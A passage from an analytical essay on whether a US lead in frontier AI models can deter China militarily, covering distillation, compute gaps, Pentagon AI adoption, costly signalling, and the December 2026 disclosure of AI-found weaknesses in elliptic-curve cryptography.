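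He also thinks policy can lengthen the lead. He would restore the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the Trump administration relaxed in January 2026, and tighten controls on chip-making equipment. He would let AI companies share information about distillation without fear of antitrust suits, and would impose sanctions on Chinese firms that practise it. He suggests that these measures, together with delayed releases, could stretch a three-month lead to 18 months, but he offers no calculation to support this. His three-month starting point is also the old Epoch figure from October 2025.

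Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon depends on models anyone can buy, so an adversary can learn from the public version without breaking into a military network. He cites as evidence the Arena leaderboard, where people choose between two models' answers. The gap between the top American and Chinese models on it has fallen from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. This is weak evidence about military use, because people choosing the answer they prefer are not testing whether a model can find a flaw in a radar's software.

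His remedy, which is more useful than his measurement, is for the Pentagon to place liaison officers inside the labs. When the officers saw a breakthrough coming, the lab would give the armed forces exclusive access before releasing the model to the public. Rivals could not begin distilling the model until its release, so a six-month delay would add about six months to the lead. But the lab would lose six months of sales, and rivals could still rediscover the method.

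### Why catching up may get harder

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018/19) that copying weapons has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built its own versions of HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's revolutionary battleship. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that engineers need not only blueprints but also know-how that comes only from years of designing, testing and repairing such systems.

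Gilli and Gilli's argument applies to some parts of AI better than others. A stolen model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips, whereas someone who steals a jet engine design still has to learn how to build the engine. The argument fits the chips very well. China has spent years trying to make the most advanced ones without the Dutch machines that American pressure has kept it from buying. A weapon or command system built around a model might also be hard to copy, even if the model is easy to copy.

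American labs have far more computing power than Chinese labs. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Because this compares only two sites, it is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

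Training runs and the experiments that precede them require computing power. Epoch doubts that copying, clever algorithms and distillation together can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though it calls its evidence limited. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening.

An advantage in computing power could outlast an advantage in models, because computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If two armed forces had equally good models for finding software flaws, the one with ten times the chips could search ten times as many programs in a week.

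Epoch acknowledges that its index probably understates the American lead because leading labs do not always release their best systems. If a lab's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and China's best model is six months behind the public one, the real lead is ten months. The armed forces benefit from the full lead only if the lab gives them access to the internal model.

### AI that builds better AI

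Amodei's strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI models now help build their successors. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up the company's work. He thought a model might build the next one on its own within one or two years.

When AI speeds up research, a lead gets longer only if the follower gains less from the same AI, for instance because it has fewer chips to run it on. Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader's AI becomes good enough to make research 1.5 times as fast. Six months later the follower reaches the same level of AI. If its research speeds up just as much, it stays six months behind, although the difference in ability grows because each month now brings more progress.

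| Follower's research speed once it has the same AI | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 18 months | Lag after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old speed | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 times the old speed | 6 months | 8.4 months | 10.8 months |
| No faster than before | 6 months | 10 months | 14 months |

The speeds are invented, but they show why Amodei's argument depends on the computing gap. Epoch similarly thinks leading labs could extend their lead by running more copies of the best AI on their own research, although in April 2026 it judged that the effect so far was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing.

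A leading lab's models speed up its own work, but selling them tends to shorten its lead, because a Chinese lab that can use Claude or GPT to write its code gets some of the same speedup. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it derives from the United States through such help, distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If most of China's progress is derived, American labs may be partly responsible for how closely China follows them.

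### What would settle the question

In late 2026 the US government tightened its chip rules, and American labs are trying to block distillation of their models. If China has kept up mainly by using American models and foreign data centres, these restrictions should increase its lag on unpublished benchmarks during 2027. If the lag stays at four to eight months, Scharre's pessimism will look justified, and chip controls will look less useful than he hopes.

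Early reports suggest a longer lag. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both figures are forecasts, and a nine-month lag would be only slightly longer than the one CAISI measured in April.

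Amodei's view would gain support if the lag kept growing in months, and not just in benchmark points, as AI took over more of the leading labs' research. It would be strong evidence against his view if a Chinese lab were first to develop a major new method, or if an open-weight model soon matched the best systems American labs had withheld. Outsiders may struggle to observe any of this if labs in both countries stop releasing their strongest models.

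Until there is such evidence, American planners can reasonably count on a lead of several months from a new model that is released publicly, and perhaps a year from one that the lab withholds from everyone else.

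## Turning models into military strength

A lead of several months in AI models helps deter an attack only if the armed forces can use the better model to change the result of a war. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that an organisation that cannot assimilate AI is like someone with "a bounteous feast" on the table and a jaw wired shut. Assimilating a model means connecting it to data and weapons, rewriting doctrine and training people. A country with a slightly worse model could have the stronger military if it does this work faster.

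### How adoption lengthens or erases a lead

Suppose the United States and China each want an AI system that directs anti-ship missiles during a battle. The United States gets a good enough model first, and China gets an equally good one three months later. If both armed forces then need 24 months to turn the model into a working system, the American system is ready in month 24 and the Chinese one in month 27, which gives the United States a three-month window of advantage. But if China needs only 12 months, its system is ready in month 15, nine months before the American one.

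The general formula is

window of advantage = model lead + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

| Case | US model lead | China's adoption time | US adoption time | US window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal adopters | 3 months | 24 months | 24 months | 3 months |
| China adopts faster | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | −9 months |
| China adopts faster, longer US lead | 18 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
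| United States adopts faster | 3 months | 24 months | 12 months | 15 months |

These figures are invented, although Scharre does hope that policy could produce an 18-month lead. Shortening adoption by a month lengthens the window as much as extending the lead by a month, and the US government has more control over its own armed forces than over Chinese labs.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argued in 2026 that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But slow adoption alone doesn't erase a lead. If both sides are equally slow, the lead remains, and it disappears only if the rival adopts faster. Even so, a three-month lead would do little for deterrence, because a government planning an invasion could wait three months.

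China and the United States can both build the data links and train the crews with an older model, then replace the model later. Adoption therefore takes longest for the first version of a system and much less time for each update. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that China starts work only when it has an equally good model. Once both sides have working systems, the window depends mostly on the lead in models and on how quickly each side installs new ones.

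### Why Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. According to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, his cases include nuclear weapons, which are expensive but require relatively little organisational change, and suicide terrorism, which is cheap but requires a lot. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and organisational change.

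Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. Carriers were expensive, and a navy also needed pilots who could land on a moving deck, crews who could refuel and rearm aircraft quickly, and admirals willing to let battleships become less important. Britain left its naval aircraft under the control of the air force for most of the next two decades, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. By 1941 Japan could send six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor.

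Nobody could keep the idea of an aircraft carrier secret, but very few countries managed to copy the American carrier force. The Soviet Union never built anything comparable, and China's first carrier entered service only in 2012. If a technology is expensive and hard to organise a military around, a lead in it can evidently last for decades even when every rival knows how it works.

AI models are much cheaper to acquire than aircraft carriers. Any government can download an open-weight model, although running many copies of it takes a lot of chips. A lasting American advantage in military AI therefore probably has to come from organisational change. An officer can use a chatbot to draft a memo without changing how the unit works, and rivals should be able to copy this almost at once. It is much harder to hand the work of a large planning staff to a few people and an AI system, or to reorganise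 a brigade around thousands of drones. On Horowitz's reasoning, these harder uses are where a military that adopts AI well could stay ahead.

### Skill and technology in land wars

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' technology differed by less than three years on average. The results were still very unequal, and he thinks the sides' methods of fighting explain more of the inequality than technology does.

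Biddle argues that firepower has been so deadly since about 1900 that armies survive only by reducing their exposure to it. They spread out, use cover, and suppress the enemy with artillery while small groups advance on their own initiative. An army that does this well suffers much less from its opponent's better weapons than one that does it badly, and mistakes become deadlier as weapons gain range and accuracy.

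Biddle's best-known example is the Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what a technological lead can do. Biddle thinks American technology was so effective partly because the Iraqis made serious errors. Many Iraqi tank crews piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in. The sand gave away their positions and did not stop American shells. In *Transformation*, a review of the book, Owens (2006) notes that even the closest prewar estimate of American losses was off by a factor of two, and that most were off by more than a factor of ten.

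Owens objects that Germany's army, which most military historians consider more skilful than its opponents in both world wars, lost both times because the Allies had more of everything and Germany made bad strategic choices. Biddle doesn't deny that numbers and equipment matter. Another review, *Military Power* (2005), interprets him as giving methods of fighting about as big a role as either.

If opponents were usually within three years of each other, the wars Biddle studied contain few tests of a very large gap. His average therefore can't rule out Amodei's view that a three-year lead in AI would be like Marines facing swordsmen, a far larger gap than three years' difference between tanks. Biddle also studied battles for territory on land, where soldiers can hide in ditches and buildings. Technology might matter more in the Taiwan Strait, where a ferry has no such cover.

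### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect whoever has the best AI model to gain an advantage quickly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gives reasons to expect a slower process in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the technologies that have shifted power between countries most were general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. Their benefits take decades to arrive because many different users must first redesign their work around them. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it or has the most advanced firms.

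The standard example, which Pruet and colleagues mention, is the electrification of factories. Owners first used electricity just to replace the central steam engine, so they kept the old layout and gained little. Productivity rose much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. That required engineers in thousands of ordinary firms, so Ding puts more weight on how many engineers a country trains than on its few best laboratories.

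If AI follows this pattern, American strength will depend less on a frontier lab's latest model than on how many mechanics, logistics officers and software engineers can use it well. The United States may not be good at spreading these skills. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which in 2026 ranked the country 24th for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore. But those figures cover civilian use, and high adoption alone hasn't made Singapore a great power. Ding's theory is about long-run economic strength, so it is better at explaining which countries become powerful over decades than which would win a war in the next few years.

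### Access, use and combat effect in the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy that made fast adoption a main goal (Department of War, 2026). The memo says that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. Officials who refuse a request for data have seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release.

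These orders address real obstacles. Much military data sits in separate systems whose owners are reluctant to share it, and new software needs formal security approval before anyone can use it on a military network. Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks", in a speech quoted by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Results so far are mixed. The Pentagon installed one version of Gemini well within the 30-day target, but *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work only at the end of August, after months of security testing.

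To judge whether the strategy is working, it helps to separate access to AI from use of it, and use from effect in combat.

Access to commercial models is now very wide. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website for using them, in December 2025. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how ChatGPT and Grok were added to the platform.

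Use has also grown quickly for an organisation of three million people. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million people had used the platform by September, and that about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at all when the second Trump administration took office. The exact number of platform users is uncertain, because a day later *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than Harper's total.

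This use is much harder to connect to fighting strength because GenAI.mil mainly helps with office work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives one example. Staff could use the time saved for training or planning, or to write more reports. The Maven Smart System, which more than 100,000 people use, is more closely connected to combat because staffs have planned real strikes with it. Even so, the war with Iran suggested that faster planning may not have changed the result much.

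Hegseth's strategy calls for measures of both usage and "mission impact", and makes future funding depend mainly on them. Usage is easy to count, but measuring impact would require something like an exercise in which two units, only one of them equipped with the new system, both have their communications jammed. Such trials would give far better evidence of military strength than the number of people who log in.

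### What still slows American forces down

Computing power is already a constraint. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that Harper covered, "We don't have the capacity." He wants staff to use smaller models where they are good enough. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so troops could lose them in wartime if an enemy cuts the connection. An army project to develop AI for use under jamming was still at an early stage in 2026.

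Officers also have to trust a system before they will rely on it in battle. The Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy, which covers testing and oversight, was partly meant to build that trust and so speed up adoption. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the Pentagon has repeatedly reorganised its AI leadership since 2018. Reducing testing and oversight may get software into use sooner, but if the software fails in an exercise, commanders may take longer to depend on it.

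Weapons take far longer to deliver than software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the most expensive programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon's quicker route is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. These delays matter for AI because a military that uses a model to find a ship in seconds still needs a missile to fire at it. Buying AI is also difficult. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials from several federal agencies said they struggled to find technical experts who could judge companies' proposals.

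Armies at war adapt much faster. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, contrasts the five to ten years that Western programmes typically take with the weeks that Russian engineers need to modify the Lancet, an attack drone that costs about $30,000 to $35,000. Operators report a weakness, such as too small a warhead, and the manufacturer changes the next batch. Ruzic thinks American problems are more institutional than technological. His evidence for the Lancet's success includes a 77.7% hit rate claimed by Russia, which has an incentive to exaggerate it. The speed of the changes is easier to believe, because both sides in Ukraine have had to keep up with each other.

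Ruzic also doubts that a country at peace can copy Ukraine's system, which depends on public donations, volunteers and people's willingness to accept risk because their country might otherwise disappear. American forces would probably speed up too if a war began, but that would be too late to deter the war.

### What China's army is trying to buy

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick et al., 2026) examined thousands of these from the previous three years. They included requests for AI to pilot vehicles, track ships, detect cyberattacks, choose targets and make deepfakes for disinformation. Many had short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA is willing to try things cheaply and see what works.

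The PLA also has close ties to civilian industry. The government gives technology companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt their products for military use, and China is very strong in batteries, robots and small drones. Ruzic argues that this gives China an established way to move commercial AI into the armed forces, whereas Western governments tend to improvise one in a crisis. He acknowledges that his account of China is inferred from visible signs, because the country's institutions are opaque.

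An army's request to a supplier shows what its officers want, and perhaps what they lack, but it is weak evidence of what the army can do. American plans can look just as impressive on paper, as Replicator's did before the program fell short. Bresnick and colleagues themselves stress the gap between developing a drone and training people to use it without hitting their own side's drones.

| | United States | China |
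|---|---|---|
| Access | Commercial models offered to three million people | Domestic models, many of them open-weight, and close ties to civilian firms |
| Use | 1.7 million people by September 2026, mostly for office work | Wide experimentation, but no reliable count of users |
| Combat effect | AI helped plan strikes in the war with Iran | Untested, since China last fought a major war in 1979 |

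The PLA is also short of data because it lacks combat experience. A model that recognises American radars, for example, has to be trained on recordings of their signals, which are not on the internet. The United States has two decades of operational data, although most of it comes from wars against much weaker opponents.

The PLA's biggest weakness may be its officers. Bresnick and colleagues write that China's leaders don't trust the army's chain of command and hope AI can make up for its inexperience. Biddle's theory gives some reason to doubt that it can, because the way of fighting he describes depends on junior officers who act on their own initiative. Owens points out that an autocracy may not be willing to give them that freedom. An AI adviser could suggest a good plan to a poor officer, but the officer would still have to notice when the advice was wrong. Bresnick and colleagues worry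 that relying on such advice could lead to misread signals and bad decisions.

Which military gains more from the same model depends largely on whether AI replaces military skill or adds to it. If it replaces skill, the PLA gains more because it has a larger skill gap to close. If a model is most useful to people who can judge and correct its advice, the United States gains more. The effect probably varies by task. Software that keeps a drone on course replaces a skilled pilot, while a tool for planning a campaign is likely to be more useful to an experienced staff.

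Nobody outside China can reliably estimate the PLA's adoption time, and the formula is very sensitive to it. In the example with a three-month lead, changing China's time from 24 months to 12 turned an American advantage into a Chinese one. Bresnick and colleagues think the United States is still ahead in computing power, talent and experience but expect any technological advantage to be short-lived.

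### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The historical cases all involve technologies that could not help anyone adopt them; an aircraft carrier, for example, could not train its own pilots. A sufficiently capable AI model might write the software that connects old databases, prepare the paperwork for a security approval, and teach each user in plain language. It could also operate existing programs as a person would, so the armed forces would not have to rebuild them. Pruet and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that a new generation of models might suddenly make many new uses possible.

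Some evidence supports this. The number of users rose from 80,000 to 1.7 million in less than two years, and people in the department had built 100,000 AI agents by April 2026, about four months after GenAI.mil opened. Few of them could have written such programs themselves. But the growth also followed orders from leadership and free access for everyone, so it is hard to say how much of it came from better models. It was also mainly in office work, where mistakes do little harm and units don't have to change how they fight.

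Other parts of adoption are harder to speed up. Suppose that 10 of the 24 months in the earlier example go to software and data, and 14 to exercises, building equipment and winning commanders' trust. If AI makes the first part five times as fast, it takes two months and the total falls to 16. Making the software and data work instantaneous would save only another two months.

The saving may also go to both sides. If only the United States benefits, its window grows from 3 months to 11 (3 + 24 − 16). But once China has an equally capable model, it can use it the same way, cutting its own adoption time to 16 months and returning the window to 3. The American advantage would last only if China lacked something besides the model, such as enough chips to run it on a large scale or people who know which work to give it.

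Frontier labs could supply skilled people as well as models. Bresnick and colleagues want the Pentagon to hire engineers and data scientists from the labs, which is one reason they regret its dispute with Anthropic. An engineer who works beside a unit for six months can find out why officers ignore a tool and fix the problem. This is a better argument for the labs' involvement than a lead in models alone, because a rival could copy a model without gaining the engineers' help in using it.

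## Deterring with capabilities that a rival cannot see

An armed force whose units use a better AI model becomes stronger in a war, but it deters nobody until a rival government learns of the change. The fourth premise of the argument for lab participation is that rivals can see the lead and believe in it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls Henry Kissinger's definition of deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the rival's belief in both. Under this definition, even strong forces do not deter a rival that has no such belief.

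### Why AI is harder to display than a missile

An analyst can use a satellite photograph to count tanks or to measure a missile and estimate its range, but the photograph doesn't show what software a weapon runs. A drone with last year's vision model looks the same as one with a new model that can find ships despite jamming.

Almost everything that matters about a military AI system is hidden from rivals. Older weapons had a milder form of this problem. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, so they looked more formidable than American ships that kept better missiles inside the hull.

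A rival learns less from watching a model at work than from watching a missile test, because the model's performance depends on data and conditions. A model that recognises nearly every ship in clear weather might miss half of them in fog. Pruet and colleagues add that models that can reason for longer are harder to assess. Benchmarks measure skills such as coding, so a rival can infer little from a high score about how many drones would reach their targets under fire.

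Labs also have stronger models than the ones they release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. A rival who tests the public version therefore learns only the minimum that the lab can do.

In one respect, though, AI is easier to inspect than a secret weapon, because Chinese engineers have used American models extensively, which they could never do with a stealth bomber. By September 2026 the hacking ability of the top models was leading Beijing to reconsider AI's dangers, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. This is some evidence for the fourth premise. But Beijing also worried about AI agents acting without oversight, and a government can fear those without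 concluding that it would lose a war over Taiwan.

### When to reveal and when to conceal

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but some military capabilities may not. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these "clandestine capabilities." In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. The Soviets eventually learned about the tracking from a spy ring, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability it had lost.

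In the earlier numerical example, the attacker goes to war if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. Suppose that chance starts at 70%, and the defender secretly acquires a capability that cuts it to 40%.

| What the defender does | Chance as the attacker sees it | Real chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals the capability | 70% | 40% | An attack that probably fails |
| Reveals it, and the attacker cannot counter it | 40% | 40% | No attack |
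| Reveals it, and the attacker undoes half its effect | 55% | 55% | An attack that probably succeeds |
| Reveals it, and the attacker undoes all of it | 70% | 70% | An attack that probably succeeds |
| Claims it without proof, and the attacker half believes the claim | 55% | 40% | An attack that probably fails |

If the attacker can counter a capability, revealing it is worse for the defender than hiding it, because the war happens anyway and the defender has lost the advantage of surprise. Claiming a capability without proving it avoids that risk, but the attacker's estimate falls below 50% only if it thinks the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

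Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that this is too sweeping for a long peacetime competition, in which a state can gain politically from revealing a capability. They expect a state to be more likely to do so if it could replace the capability and its rival would struggle to respond. Their argument implies that a government should reveal a capability when the gain in deterrence exceeds the loss in wartime effectiveness.

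Their 2017 article gives an example at each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme was unique and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

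Governments can also reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival with an incomplete picture may spend heavily on the wrong countermeasures.

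Secrecy also has military drawbacks. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform worse than expected if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, secret capabilities may appear only as "magic pixie dust" that players must take on trust. This is a serious problem for AI systems, because officers have to use them for some time before they know when to rely on them.

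However, revealing a capability can help a rival build it too. Allison, Herzog and colleagues debate this danger in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). It is probably greater for AI than for submarines, because AI labs reproduce each other's methods so quickly.

### A swarm, a planning system and a software flaw

A drone swarm is a good candidate for display because much of its effect comes from numbers, which China could not counter just by knowing about them. China would need more interceptors, guns and escorts, which take money and time. But heavier jamming could stop many of the drones, so Taiwan and the United States would do well to show how many they have and hide how they navigate.

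A planning system loses little when a rival learns about it because it does not depend on a single weakness that the rival could fix. However, it is difficult to prove that the system plans well. A film of a computer producing a plan in minutes would not show Chinese observers whether the plan would work. An exercise would be more convincing if umpires removed ships and airfields without warning and the forces reorganised their attack within the hour.

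A software flaw is hard to use as a deterrent. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in the system that China's army would use to load its invasion ships. Naming the flaw would let Chinese engineers repair it, perhaps within days. But if the United States said only that its hackers could stop the loading, China would probably dismiss the claim as a bluff.

Models such as Claude Mythos may ease this dilemma. Exposing a flaw is a real sacrifice when a team of experts would need a year to find another. An American agency whose model finds dozens can expose one to suggest that it has others. China could repair that flaw, but the United States could still find more. This works only while China lacks a comparable model. With one, Chinese engineers could search their own systems and remove most of the remaining flaws.

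### Signals that are expensive to fake

A rival learns from a claim only if a government without the capability would not make it. Suppose a government gains 10 from being believed. It loses almost nothing by issuing a press release, so a government with a useless weapon would issue one too, and the rival learns nothing. With a public test, the government might lose 3 if the weapon works and 15, through embarrassment, if it fails. Only a government that expects success would run the test, so the rival has reason to believe what it sees.

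Political scientists call such actions costly signals. James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A government ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it later if it backs down, such as publicly promising to defend an ally. It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for instance by building weapons or moving troops.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They added costs that a sender commits to bear in instalments, and costs that it incurs now but may later recover. One of their cases is Anthropic, which delayed releasing its first Claude model, giving up an early commercial lead to show caution.

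"Decoding Intentions," a paper on AI and costly signals, is mainly about what governments and companies intend. Deterring a rival with a lead in AI also requires proof of ability, which a government cannot provide by tying its hands with public commitments. A president who promises to defend Taiwan shows willingness to fight, but Beijing cannot learn from the promise whether American drones can find a ferry in fog. Sunk costs, meaning money already spent, are better evidence of ability because a government is unlikely to buy thousands of drones that it knows to be useless, though it may still buy drones that it wrongly thinks are good.

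| Signal | What a rival can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Whether units can use the system together | How it copes with a real enemy, and how far the organisers staged the result |
| Combat use | Whether it works in war | How much of the result came from AI, and how it would do against a stronger opponent |
| Visible stocks | Numbers, size and rough range | The quality of the software |
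| Data centres | Computing capacity and money spent | What the computers are running |

Combat use is the hardest of these to fake, but it gives rivals wreckage, recordings and time to adapt. The strikes on Iran showed that American forces could keep up a very heavy campaign, but not how much AI contributed to it.

Visible stocks of drones and launchers would do the most to deter an attack on Taiwan, because China can count them and numbers matter most against an invasion fleet. Drones already stored on the island would also look more threatening than plans to produce them in Ohio or Texas.

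### Counting a country's AI capacity

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. They also cost too much to build as a bluff. But companies build them mainly to sell AI services, so the spending is weak evidence of a government's willingness to fight.

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI propose a way to turn this visible capacity into a measure of national strength. National inference compute would be the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. With output measured in tokens, a simple version would be

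national inference compute = AI chips × share running models × tokens per chip per second

If a country has 5 million AI chips, roughly the paper's minimum estimate for the United States, and 60% of them are running models at 500 tokens a second each, it produces 1.5 billion tokens a second. If the same chips run a more capable model at only 50 tokens a second each, they produce 150 million. An outside analyst can estimate the number of chips fairly well, but not which model they run or how efficiently they run it.

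The measure would therefore be a better guide to how much AI work a country can do than to how good that work is. The quantity is still worth knowing, because the amount of computing power matters in tasks such as searching for software flaws, and a rival can see the data centers that supply it.

Most of those chips serve civilian customers, so the paper also proposes measuring compute mobilisation latency, which is how long computing power takes to become available after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country that needs 60 days to redirect its data centres may have less military AI in a two-week crisis than a smaller rival that needs three days. A government could demonstrate a short delay by rehearsing the transfer in public, though a rival might mistake the rehearsal for preparations to attack.

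### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates. They had consulted closely with the US government about what to disclose and when.

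The NSA had referred to the discoveries on December 2, when it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster. The strongest outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, so his statement was an ally's assessment, not an independent discovery.

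Within hours, outsiders had guessed much of what the companies had withheld. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) drew his inference from the NSA's instructions. The agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two relatively large ones. (Elliptic curves are the basis of a common way of agreeing on secret keys.) It did not list RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and it accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. Valsorda concluded that widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

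He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers. Three agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which he thought could mean the attack is barely practical and very expensive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reached a similar view of the algorithms in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He reasoned that if RSA was still acceptable, AI had probably made no progress on factoring.

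Other clues conflicted with this. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) records that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the research had not broken the version of RSA used in online finance.

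Leaks had already given rivals a hint. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, int08h (2026) quotes a November 30 report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. The report named discrete logarithms, the family of problems behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that by December 5 the rumours had gone from vague to specific within days.

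Chinese officials could read all of this. The Beijing Daily article *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) relayed the NSA's warning on December 3. China's public-key standard, SM2, normally uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if the weakness is general, Beijing now knows roughly which of its systems to replace.

The disclosure's stated purpose was defensive. Solely as a way to deter China, it would look strange, because it revealed a capability that China can counter by adopting new algorithms. The companies said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and both moved up their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. CANOPY WING exploited weaknesses only in Soviet systems, but Americans also use the vulnerable algorithms, and the United States could not repair its own systems on a large scale without alerting everyone else.

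The defensive measures made the claim more believable than a boast would have, because replacing cryptography years ahead of schedule is expensive and would make little sense if the discovery were false. Valsorda noticed that the NSA had dropped its long-standing objection to combining old and new algorithms, apparently because it wanted people to move quickly. These were sunk costs in Fearon's sense, although nobody incurred them to impress Beijing.

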